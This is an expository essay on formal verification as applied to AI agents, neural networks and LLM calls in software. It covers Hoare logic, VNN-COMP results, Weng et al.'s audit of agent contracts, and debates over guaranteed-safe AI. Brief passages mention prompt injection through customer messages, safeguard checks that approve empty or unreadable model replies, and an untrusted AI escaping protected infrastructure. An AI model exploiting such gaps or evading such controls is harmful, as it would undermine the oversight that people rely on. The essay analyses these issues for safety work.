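*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced GOAL, a programming language for agents. A GOAL agent has beliefs, goals and action rules. The beliefs and goals are logical formulas. An agent cannot have a goal that it believes it has already achieved, so it drops each goal as soon as it believes it has succeeded.

Their example is an agent that buys two philosophy books online. It has four rules, one of which is:

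    B in_cart(book) ∧ G bought(book) → do(pay_cart)

Here B means "the agent believes that" and G means "the agent has the goal that". An agent that believes a book is in its cart and has the goal of buying that book may pay for the contents of the cart. The program leaves the order of actions open, so the agent may buy the books together or one at a time.

GOAL has its own Hoare rule for statements of this form, where ψ is the condition and a is the action:

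| If these hold | then this holds |
|---|---|
| {P ∧ ψ} a {Q} and P ∧ ¬ψ → Q | {P} ψ → do(a) {Q} |

The two premises cover two cases. If ψ is true, the agent tries the action, and Q must be true afterwards. If ψ is false, nothing happens, so Q must be true already.

For example, let P and Q both be the assertion "the agent believes it has bought the book, or it believes the book is in the cart and has the goal of buying it". The payment rule's second premise holds because P and Q are the same. The first premise needs a triple for pay_cart. The programmer supplies one stating that if the agent believes that it is on the cart page and that the book is in the cart, then after paying it believes it has bought the book. On any other page the action cannot run, and a failed attempt changes nothing. The programmer must also state that no action makes the agent stop believing it has bought a book.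 Together, these facts imply that Q holds in every case.

De Boer and colleagues prove that their system is complete, meaning that every true triple about an action or a rule has a proof. The theorem assumes that the programmer has given a complete account of the actions that change beliefs, such as pay_cart. Cook's theorem for while programs similarly assumes the facts of arithmetic.

All the assertions in these proofs are about the agent's beliefs and goals, not the customer's bank account or the bookshop's warehouse. If the bank declines the payment and the agent records the books as bought anyway, the triple for pay_cart is still true even though no books will arrive.

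De Boer and colleagues mainly set out to prove that the shopping agent will eventually believe it has bought both books. They assume that no rule has to wait forever for its turn, which excludes an agent that does nothing. Even so, the four rules as printed can lead to a dead end. When both books are in the cart, one rule lets the agent go back to the shop's main page without paying. It can pay only from the cart page, which it can reach only by adding a wanted book that is not yet in the cart. No such book is left, so the agent is stuck. One repair would be to let the agent leave the cart page only if a book it wants is still missing from the cart. People can find mistakes like this because the program is four lines long and each line has a meaning they can check.

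### A neural network as a program

In an agent built on a language model, the policy generator is a neural network with billions of numerical weights. The network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one. A single pass through a typical network is a long series of assignments that multiply numbers by fixed weights, add the results, and apply a simple function such as max(0, z), called a ReLU. The pass has no loops, so it always ends, and a proof about it needs no loop invariant.

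The most common triple about a network concerns its robustness. Suppose that a network N puts an image x in class c. The claim is that small changes to the image will not affect the class:

    {every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x}
    class := N(x′)
    {class = c}

In principle, we could calculate a neural network's weakest precondition with Hoare's assignment rule. But each ReLU has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Interval bound propagation avoids listing these combinations by starting with the range of each input and calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value.

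An example network has one input x and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). Its output is y = h₁ − h₂, and it classifies x as "positive" if y is greater than zero. When x = 2, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 1. The table gives the ranges when x can differ from 2 by up to ε.

| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1 to 3 |
| h₁ | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1 to 3 |
| h₂ | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0 to 2 |
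| y = h₁ − h₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 3 |

The lower bound for y is the lowest value of h₁ minus the highest value of h₂. For ε = 0.25 this is 0.5, which proves that the answer stays "positive". For ε = 1 the lower bound is −1, so the method fails to prove the claim, even though the claim is true because y = x − (x − 1) = 1 for every x between 1 and 3. The bound of −1 combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 2, which requires x = 3.

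The error grows with depth because the ranges do not record that neurons depend on the same input. Each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. If every neuron adds or subtracts two neurons from the layer before, the ranges can double in width at each layer. After ten layers they can be 1,024 times as wide as at the start, while the actual values hardly vary.

There are two ways to tighten the bounds. One is to divide the problem into smaller cases. Splitting the range from 1 to 3 into four equal pieces gives a lower bound of 0.5 on each piece, which proves the claim for ε = 1. The other is to describe each neuron by a formula in x instead of a range, so that the two x's cancel. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, bounds the neurons with linear formulas and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Splitting can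 prove more, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.

### What current verifiers can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. There had been eight the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported. Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks in 30 sets, including these:

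| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice meets a stated condition for given ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its full scale |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same under changes to as few as one pixel or as many as all of them |

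The table gives the sizes of the tasks, but the tools do not solve all of them. Another set of tasks comes from image classifiers that their developers trained to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The first two rows below are for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and the third is for the harder TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

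| Network and allowed change | Correctly classified | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network classifies more images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proves fewer of them robust and runs out of time more than twice as often. A change of 2/255 is too small for most people to notice. When the allowed change was 8/255, the networks trained for it classified about 57% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier proved about 35% both correct and robust.

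Language models are also transformers, but much larger than the ones in the competition. A model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 40,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The designers simplified even those two, cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one of the standard operations, because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear steps than simpler networks and are harder to verify. VGG16 is much closer in size to a language model, but some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

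A language model generates text one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input. If a verifier's bounds allow more than one first token, a proof has to cover all of those tokens and every continuation of each.

### When there is no formula for the postcondition

Faster computers and better algorithms could reduce the problem of size, but they would not supply a postcondition. "The class is c" is easy to express because it means that the output for c is larger than the others. Nobody has a formula over a language model's inputs and activations that means "this reply is harmful" or "this reply is honest".

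One workaround is to use a second neural network in place of the missing formula. In one set of competition tasks, a network generates pictures of the road as a car's camera would see it, with another vehicle at a requested distance. No formula over pixels means "this picture shows a vehicle 20 metres away", so the designers attach a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools try to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network makes the same mistake for a whole range of pictures, the proof can succeed even though the pictures are wrong.

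In another set of tasks, safeNLP, the networks classify sentences, for instance by whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixels can, so the designers rephrase each sentence in many ways and use a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. They then find the smallest box that contains all these points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box.

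safeNLP shows that researchers can state and check a precise property of a language classifier, but the property covers much less than "the system answers this question honestly". The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces its input numbers. Paraphrases that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box that the proof covers. People defined the classes by labelling example sentences, so a proof would not reveal a wrong label.

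### Are such proofs overrated?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library for Python, gives three reasons for doubt in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety research, but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

The first reason is that even a model with a few billion parameters has far too many weights for verification tools to be useful. He adds that treating a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant.

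His second reason concerns the accuracy of the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a verifier that would prove an AI system is safe according to a formal model of the world and a safety specification. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. As an example, he cites Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

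The third argument is about using AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He likes verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people would still have to deal with its risks. He also thinks that restricting AI to tools is unstable, since anyone can put a tool in a loop and ask it what to do next.

Researchers in neural network verification have a good answer to the objection about rounding. If a proof shows that the output is at least 0.5, as in the two-neuron example, a rounding error of 0.0001 cannot change the class. Some verifiers, including PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can account for rounding in their bounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and that results very close to a boundary can depend on how a particular machine runs the network. Hatfield-Dodds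 is right about those cases, but he goes too far in calling the conclusions irrelevant in general.

The most promising proposal for handling large networks is to verify a smaller one instead. The designers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers as filters for inputs to larger language systems. Engineers could then prove properties of the filter without analysing the language model behind it. Some small networks also matter in their own right, such as the one for aircraft collision avoidance, which has only 13,000 parameters.

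But a filter is useful only if its classes match what people want to block, so this answer does not solve the problem of the missing formula. It also does not answer the objection about world models. Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case against proofs that a whole language model is safe, but a weaker one against proofs about small components whose requirements people can write down.

### One model call as the command

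A language model can also be a single step inside an ordinary program. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat one call to a model as the command C. The program puts its current data into a prompt, the model replies, and the program acts on the reply. The contract covers what must be true before the call, what the prompt must contain, and which replies the program may accept.

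Without knowing anything about the model, a proof can treat the call as an arbitrary choice of text:

    reply := any text;
    if reply names an offered tool then run that tool else stop

Assigning the model's reply to a variable guarantees nothing about the reply. If the program then tests that the reply names an offered tool, and runs a tool only when the test passes, it is easy to prove that the program never runs any other tool. This postcondition holds however the model behaves, because the code checks it. The test does not check whether the model picked the best tool.

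Weng and colleagues give each constraint in a contract one of three assurance levels. The examples here apply them to refunds.

| Level | What the program does | Example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | The prompt forbids refunds above the price | A mistake by the model, or an instruction hidden in a customer's message |
| Code-checked | Tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | The program compares each refund with the price | A bug in the check |
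| Capability-bound | Gives the model no means of breaking the constraint | The model has no tool that pays refunds | An overlooked tool that also pays customers |

In their own account a capability-bound constraint cannot fail at all, which overlooks cases like the refund agent's transfer tool.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call language models. The agents contain 13.4 million lines of code and include coding assistants such as Codex and Gemini CLI, as well as systems for research, web browsing and finance. Of the models' outputs, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those take effect without anyone seeing them.

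A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent account of what each contract should contain. One AI agent described the purpose of each call, but not how the code achieved it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to write the contract the call should have. A third extracted the actual contract from the code, and a fourth compared the two. Three of the researchers checked the agents' work, some steps in full and others by sampling.

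The researchers found that 78% of the constraints already in the programs were code-checked or capability-bound. But 63% of the constraints the calls needed were unmet, usually because a check covered only some values or some paths through the code. Although 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole contract. The researchers also showed that some of the gaps cause failures in running systems, and that small code changes can prevent them.

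The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is because a typical contract had four constraints. A program that met each one 37% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The 63% figure is more informative, although it depends on what the AI agents and the reviewers considered necessary. The reviewers usually agreed, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that every constraint was needed.

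Of the constraints on replies, 72% were unmet, although almost all the reply checks that did exist were in code. Many of these checks tested for the wrong thing. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or to begin its answer with "No". The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers "no" in lower case or refuses to answer. An optional safety feature in Gemini CLI has a similar fault. It asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy, and allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable.

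Capability limits were rarer still, with only a quarter of the constraints that needed one having it. Of the constraints that needed a capability limit, 40% had just a code check and 8% relied on the prompt. The most common fault was calling the model without first properly checking the inputs that the call depended on, which occurred in 330 cases across 34 of the 40 systems.

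## Preconditions and an open world

Unchecked inputs are dangerous because a Hoare triple guarantees nothing about a run that starts when the precondition is false. For example, the division contract does not cover calls where y = 0.

In the extreme case, no state satisfies the precondition, so the triple is true but useless. For example, {false} C {Q} is true for every program C and every postcondition Q. A programmer can accidentally cause the same problem by writing a long precondition that contradicts itself. A sound verifier may then accept any postcondition, even a wrong one.

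A sensible precondition can also turn out to be false. The refund agent's proof assumes that 0 ≤ refunded ≤ price at the start. Suppose the shop imports an old order with a price of 300, on which an employee has already refunded 350. The tool rejects every further request, so "refunded" stays at 350, above the price. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to this order because the order violates its precondition.

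### A ceiling on a field and a ceiling on money

The description of each action contains further assumptions. In the refund proof, an accepted refund(a) is the assignment refunded := refunded + a. In the shop, it is also an instruction to a bank to send money. The proof puts a ceiling on a database field. To get a ceiling on money, the shop needs another assumption:

    money returned to the customer = refunded

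Hoare's rules cannot establish this, because the left-hand side describes something outside the program. The transfer tool made it false by paying from a different account, and people who never use the agent's tools can make it false too. Suppose the agent refunds 300, the customer then disputes the original card payment, and the bank returns another 300 directly. Taking tools away from the agent would not prevent the second payment, because the agent had no part in it.

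The shop could add a variable, "disputed", for money the bank has returned, and require refunded + disputed ≤ price. The refund tool can check this sum before it pays. But the model now includes the bank's action, which does not preserve the condition. If refunded = 300 and disputed = 0, a successful dispute raises the total to 600. No check in the refund tool can prevent this, because the bank acts after the refund. The shop needs a commitment from the bank, for instance that it will reject disputes over money the shop has already returned.

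Enlarging the model was useful because it turned an invisible error into a failed proof, but somebody had to think of card disputes first. The bank might also carry out one instruction twice, or an employee might send the customer a voucher.

### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy describes what he calls the qualification problem, which he met when trying to express common-sense knowledge in logic. Stating fully when an action will succeed seems to require an impractical number of conditions. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. Even if we add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, somebody will still think of another.

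McCarthy also imagines giving someone a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The person suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the person proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy gives up and explains the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

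The bridge and the leak affect different kinds of claim. The bank's second payment resembles the bridge because it is another way of getting the same result, and it breaks the ceiling. To show that an agent stays within a limit, one must therefore find every route past that limit. A closed bank account resembles the leak because it stops a refund from arriving. The ceiling still holds, but the claim that the customer got paid is false, so to show that an agent succeeds, one must find every obstacle.

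McCarthy's remedy is a rule for jumping to conclusions. We assume that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it except what follows from the known facts. More generally, let A(P) be what we know about a property P. For any candidate property Φ, circumscription lets us assume:

    A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x". If Φ fits the known facts, and everything with Φ also has P, then we may conclude that nothing without Φ has P. For the shop, let P(x) mean "x can return money to the customer", and suppose the only known fact is that the refund tool can. If Φ(x) means "x is the refund tool", both conditions hold, so we conclude that only the refund tool can return money.

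When the shop learns about card disputes, Φ no longer fits the facts, and the shop can no longer draw the conclusion. Adding a premise never invalidates an ordinary proof, so the refund proof remains valid, but the shop has to give up its conjecture that the proof covered every way of returning money.

McCarthy accepts that the conclusion is a conjecture. In a puzzle, convention guarantees that there is no bridge, but someone beside a real river would have to look for one. He doubts that probabilities can replace this kind of reasoning, because people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of the bridge or the sea monster, let alone estimated how likely either is.

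### Proofs about models

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat were sceptical, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that there is no reason to think a proof of the warning program would have prevented the false alarm. Designers first form a model of the world, which leaves most things out, and then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but not that the model resembles the world, and the designers' model left out the moon. Smith prefers to say that such proofs demonstrate "relative consistency" rather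 than correctness.

Smith thinks the need for proof can push designers towards the wrong claims. Designers can prove little about how human operators will behave, so they specify the system's internal actions instead. They can then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain wire by three volts, but people need to know that it will launch a missile only if an attack is real.

He uses a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees to show how hard it is to state the conditions of use. A customer might put a working toaster inside it, run it upside down or unplug it. We would blame the customer each time, but a proof can exclude these cases only if the specification describes proper use. Simulation does not remove the difficulty, because programmers build a simulator from the same kind of model, and if they have forgotten the moon, the simulator will not include it either.

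Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) applied the argument to the computer itself. In *Program Verification*, he held that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which cause physical events. A running computer might have a faulty chip, and we can learn how it behaves only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing partly against Hoare's statement that we can, in principle, deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

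In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said researchers did not claim to give absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that the supposed straw man was Hoare's own position. He also challenged his critics to verify the programs of cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves in flight, as the missiles generated them. Checking each action, as the refund tool does, avoids having to verify a program that does not exist until runtime, but it still assumes that the hardware runs the checks correctly.

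Other replies were more careful. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports that William Bevier and two colleagues saw verification as a physical science that aims to make accurate predictions. They argued that if engineers describe a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between the mathematics and the hardware is small, and that rejecting proofs because of this gap would mean rejecting all mathematical models of the physical world. John Dobson and Brian Randell treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, and blamed both sides for the quarrel, since some supporters had exaggerated what verification could do.

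Barwise compares verification with the rest of applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world if the model fits well enough, and usually only experience can show that it does. He sees no reason to treat computers as a special case, except that our models of them are better than most, because people designed the machines and understand how they work.

The engineer Peter Ladkin attempts a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer* (2019). He points out that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any real program running on real hardware satisfies it. This refutes the claim that no such proof is possible, but even a broken program satisfies that specification, so an engineer learns nothing about the machine from the proof.

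Verified systems in use provide more useful evidence. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) argues that Fetzer's objection succeeds only against someone who thinks proofs can replace testing altogether. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the seL4 operating-system kernel, what its developers still test after verifying all its functions. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it leaves out, timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether its interface does what they intended. Paulson also mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler, and says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code.

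This is a good answer to Fetzer. Manufacturers build chips to match a model, sell many identical copies, and can discard the ones that fail. It is a weaker answer to Smith, because natural objects such as the moon are not built to match a specification. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who signed the 1989 letter, later took a view close to Smith's. A blog post by egdaylight quotes her as writing that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

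### Operating domains and modes

Engineers who build automated vehicles limit how much of the open world the vehicle has to handle. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. It may cover certain types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The engineers list these conditions rather than everything that could go wrong, and the automated system may drive only in them.

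An operational design domain is a precondition that must hold throughout the journey, not only at the start. It reduces the qualification problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a car restricted to dry motorways in daylight can still encounter a ladder that has fallen off a lorry. The car must also detect when it is leaving its domain, using only what its sensors measure.

In *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, Beggs and Tucker (2018) explain how a proof can allow for imperfect measurement. They distinguish what a physical system does, what its sensors measure, what a mathematical model predicts, and what the software computes. The software takes a measurement at regular intervals and calculates the system's path until the next measurement. The proof must show that the actual path stays within some distance η of the calculated path.

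For example, suppose a car measures its position every half second with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and between measurements its actual velocity differs from the calculated velocity by at most 1 metre per second. Then

    η = 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 metre

If the calculated path stays more than 1 metre from every obstacle, the car will not hit one. The calculation treats the car as a point, so a real system would add the car's dimensions to this margin. Beggs and Tucker acknowledge that sensors eventually fail. If the sensor error grows to 3 metres, the precondition is false and the proof no longer guarantees that the car will avoid obstacles.

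No single model covers everything that a complex machine does, so Beggs and Tucker divide its behaviour into modes. Each mode can have its own model and controls. Wheel brakes, for instance, are of little use when an aeroplane is in the air. Some modes exist for situations that no reliable model describes. The software also needs rules for changing from one mode to another. The following table shows how this might work for a car that travels at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

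| Mode | Entry condition | Guarantee | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | Mapped motorway; measured clear view of at least 150 m | The car can stop within its clear view | A reading below 150 m |
| Controlled stop | Actual clear view of at least 105 m; working brakes | The car stops within 105 m | The car is stationary |
| Fallback | None | The software sends a braking command and a warning signal | A person takes over |

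Hoare's sequence and consequence rules require that whatever holds when the car leaves one mode implies the entry condition of the next. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. A reaction time of half a second adds 15 metres, which gives the 105 metres in the table.

The car has to start leaving its domain while it can still do so safely. Suppose that fog comes down, the sensor can be wrong by up to 10 metres, and the clear view can shrink by up to 20 metres between readings. When the first reading below 150 metres arrives, the previous reading was at least 150. The actual view was therefore at least 140 metres then and is at least 120 now, which leaves enough room to stop. If the engineers had set the limit at 110 metres instead, the same calculation would guarantee a view of only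 80 metres, and the car could leave motorway driving too late for a controlled stop.

The system also needs a fallback mode for situations that no other mode covers, because Beggs and Tucker hold that an autonomous system's software should cope with any data its physical components may send. This mode has no entry condition, but it also has the weakest guarantee. Nobody can prove that a car will avoid a collision from every starting state, since the collision may be a tenth of a second away. It is only possible to prove that the software will send certain signals, which is the kind of internal claim that Smith complained about.

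The refund agent could have modes too. It might pay automatically only if the order costs at most 300 and the bank reports no dispute, and pass every other case to an employee. This would narrow the conditions the shop has to reason about, but a customer could still open a dispute an hour after the refund.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticised for depending on an accurate world model. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against both. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

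Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on conditions staying much the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers, now used to such cars, drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

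The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overestimate what could happen. For example, a model of the bank might allow a payment to arrive at any time within ten days, so that a proof would hold whichever day it came. This covers uncertainty about effects the modellers have thought of, but it does not help with card disputes if the model has no variable for them. Requiring the model to cover every relevant effect restates the qualification problem as a condition that the engineers must meet.

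*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that advocates of formal verification will not soon be able to meet its preconditions for the threats that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and even with such rules, engineers would need precise data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of structural engineers, who calculate how likely a bridge is to fail. Their result is an estimate, not a proof that the bridge will stand.

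He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. In Dickson's view, predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as hard. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million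 petabytes.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the DNA machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and checking every transistor may be impossible. This extends Fetzer's objection to include an adversary. A manufacturer can test for accidental faults, but someone who wants to hide a back door will design it to pass the tests.

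A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he criticises a more ambitious proposal than the one researchers had made. One of the researchers' examples was a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof requires a list of forbidden sequences, a reliable comparison, and hardware that will not run without that comparison, but it doesn't require a simulated body. The objection is fair, but a new pathogen would not be on the list. The proof would show that the machine never makes a listed sequence, which is a claim about symbols, like the ceiling on the database field. It would not show that the machine never makes anything harmful, because that depends on what happens in people's bodies.

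### What the two sides disagree about

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson in the comments. He agreed with many of the specific points but thought that physics is in much better shape than Dickson suggested. He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He added that engineers don't need a method that can verify every possible system, because they can design systems so that a proof is possible. Even an untrusted AI could supply a design and its proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design.

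Another commenter questioned whether the laws of physics help much in practice. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements because they cannot derive what they need from the basic theory. Someone who knew only quantum field theory would not know how water freezes under pressure.

But complete knowledge of physics would not settle the disagreement, because a shop that knew the position of every particle in the bank would still have to decide which events count as returning money. A further comment gives an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflow, a common security hole. It is far harder to prove that the program will never send some harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because that proof would also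 have to cover other people's code.

Omohundro and Dickson disagree about whether the serious harms must pass through something that engineers can design and model. If so, engineers can prove their guarantee at that point. Suppose the shop puts the customer's 300 in a separate account that both refunds and card disputes must draw on. If the bank never lets the balance fall below zero, the customer cannot get back more than 300 from that account, even by a route the shop has not thought of. The guarantee also requires that the customer cannot be repaid from any other source, but that is easier to check than a complete model of the bank.

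Most of Omohundro's goals are of this kind. He wants software without security holes, hardware that does not leak cryptographic keys, and provable controls on the computers that run AI systems. Dickson, by contrast, is thinking of threats that act through human bodies and minds. A chatbot's reply might mislead a stranger who reads it months later on another website, and no component in between has a specification. Omohundro accepts that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. Even if his approach worked, it would cover only the infrastructure that people had rebuilt to use it.

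Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, while Dickson expected it to help with theorem proving long before it helped with models and specifications. More recently, Ding and colleagues described the bottleneck moving from proofs to specifications, which gives both expectations some support. FM-Agent can look for a function's specification in the code that calls it, but there is no such code in which to find a specification of harmless DNA.

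In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of harm must be incomplete, which supports Dickson. But Young's remedy, limits that hardware enforces physically, is close to Omohundro's. Such limits prevent only harms that need the limited resource, so an empty account stops an agent from overspending but not from sending a misleading message.

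## Postconditions and outcomes that are hard to write down

People can get a postcondition wrong even for a small program that never touches the outside world. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of n numbers into ascending order, and gives it this postcondition:

    a[1] ≤ a[2] ≤ … ≤ a[n]

A routine that replaces every number with 0 satisfies the postcondition that each number is at most the next, because 0 ≤ 0. This is easy to prove with the loop invariant that every entry visited so far is 0, since the loop visits every entry before it ends.

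The postcondition needs another clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The routine has overwritten the original list by the time it ends, so the precondition must give the original contents a name that this clause can refer to. The clause also needs careful wording, and the table shows what different versions allow when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Postcondition | A wrong output that it allows |
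|---|---|
| The output is in order | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, and every output value occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and the input and output contain the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and each value occurs equally often in both | None |

Nobody could have found the missing clause by studying the proof, because Hoare's rules establish only that the program meets the stated postcondition. Omitting the clause makes the proof easier, since the consequence rule turns any proof of the full postcondition into a proof of the weaker one.

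There are other ways to find the error. Anyone who runs the routine on 3, 1, 3 and looks at the result will notice it. Trying to prove that a calling program is correct may also reveal it. If a program sorts a list of prices and then adds them up, its programmer cannot prove that the total is right, because the sorting contract does not guarantee that the routine keeps every price.

### What has to stay the same

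The full postcondition requires the routine to sort the list correctly, but the routine could still set a customer's account balance to zero, because the postcondition describes only the list. To rule this out, the programmer must also state what the routine leaves unchanged, which could be almost everything in the computer.

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. If a system has 10 actions and 100 facts, and each action changes two facts, a full description needs 20 statements about what changes and 980 about what does not. Unlike the qualification problem, the frame problem arises even when we know that the action will succeed.

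Planning languages avoid the 980 statements by convention. Each action has lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the planner assumes that all other facts stay the same. If the lists omit an effect, the planner wrongly assumes that the affected fact has not changed.

We can often tell from a program's text what it leaves unchanged. If R is true before C runs, and C never assigns to any variable in R, then R should still be true afterwards, so {P} C {Q} should give us {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}. But this fails if C changes one of R's variables under another name.

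Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, solves this problem with a new connective. The assertion P * R is true if memory divides into two parts with no location in common, where P is true of one part and R is true of the other. A triple in separation logic also guarantees that the program uses only the memory that its precondition describes and any that it allocates for itself. This makes the frame rule sound:

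| If this holds | then this holds |
|---|---|
| {P} C {Q}, and C assigns to no variable in R | {P * R} C {Q * R} |

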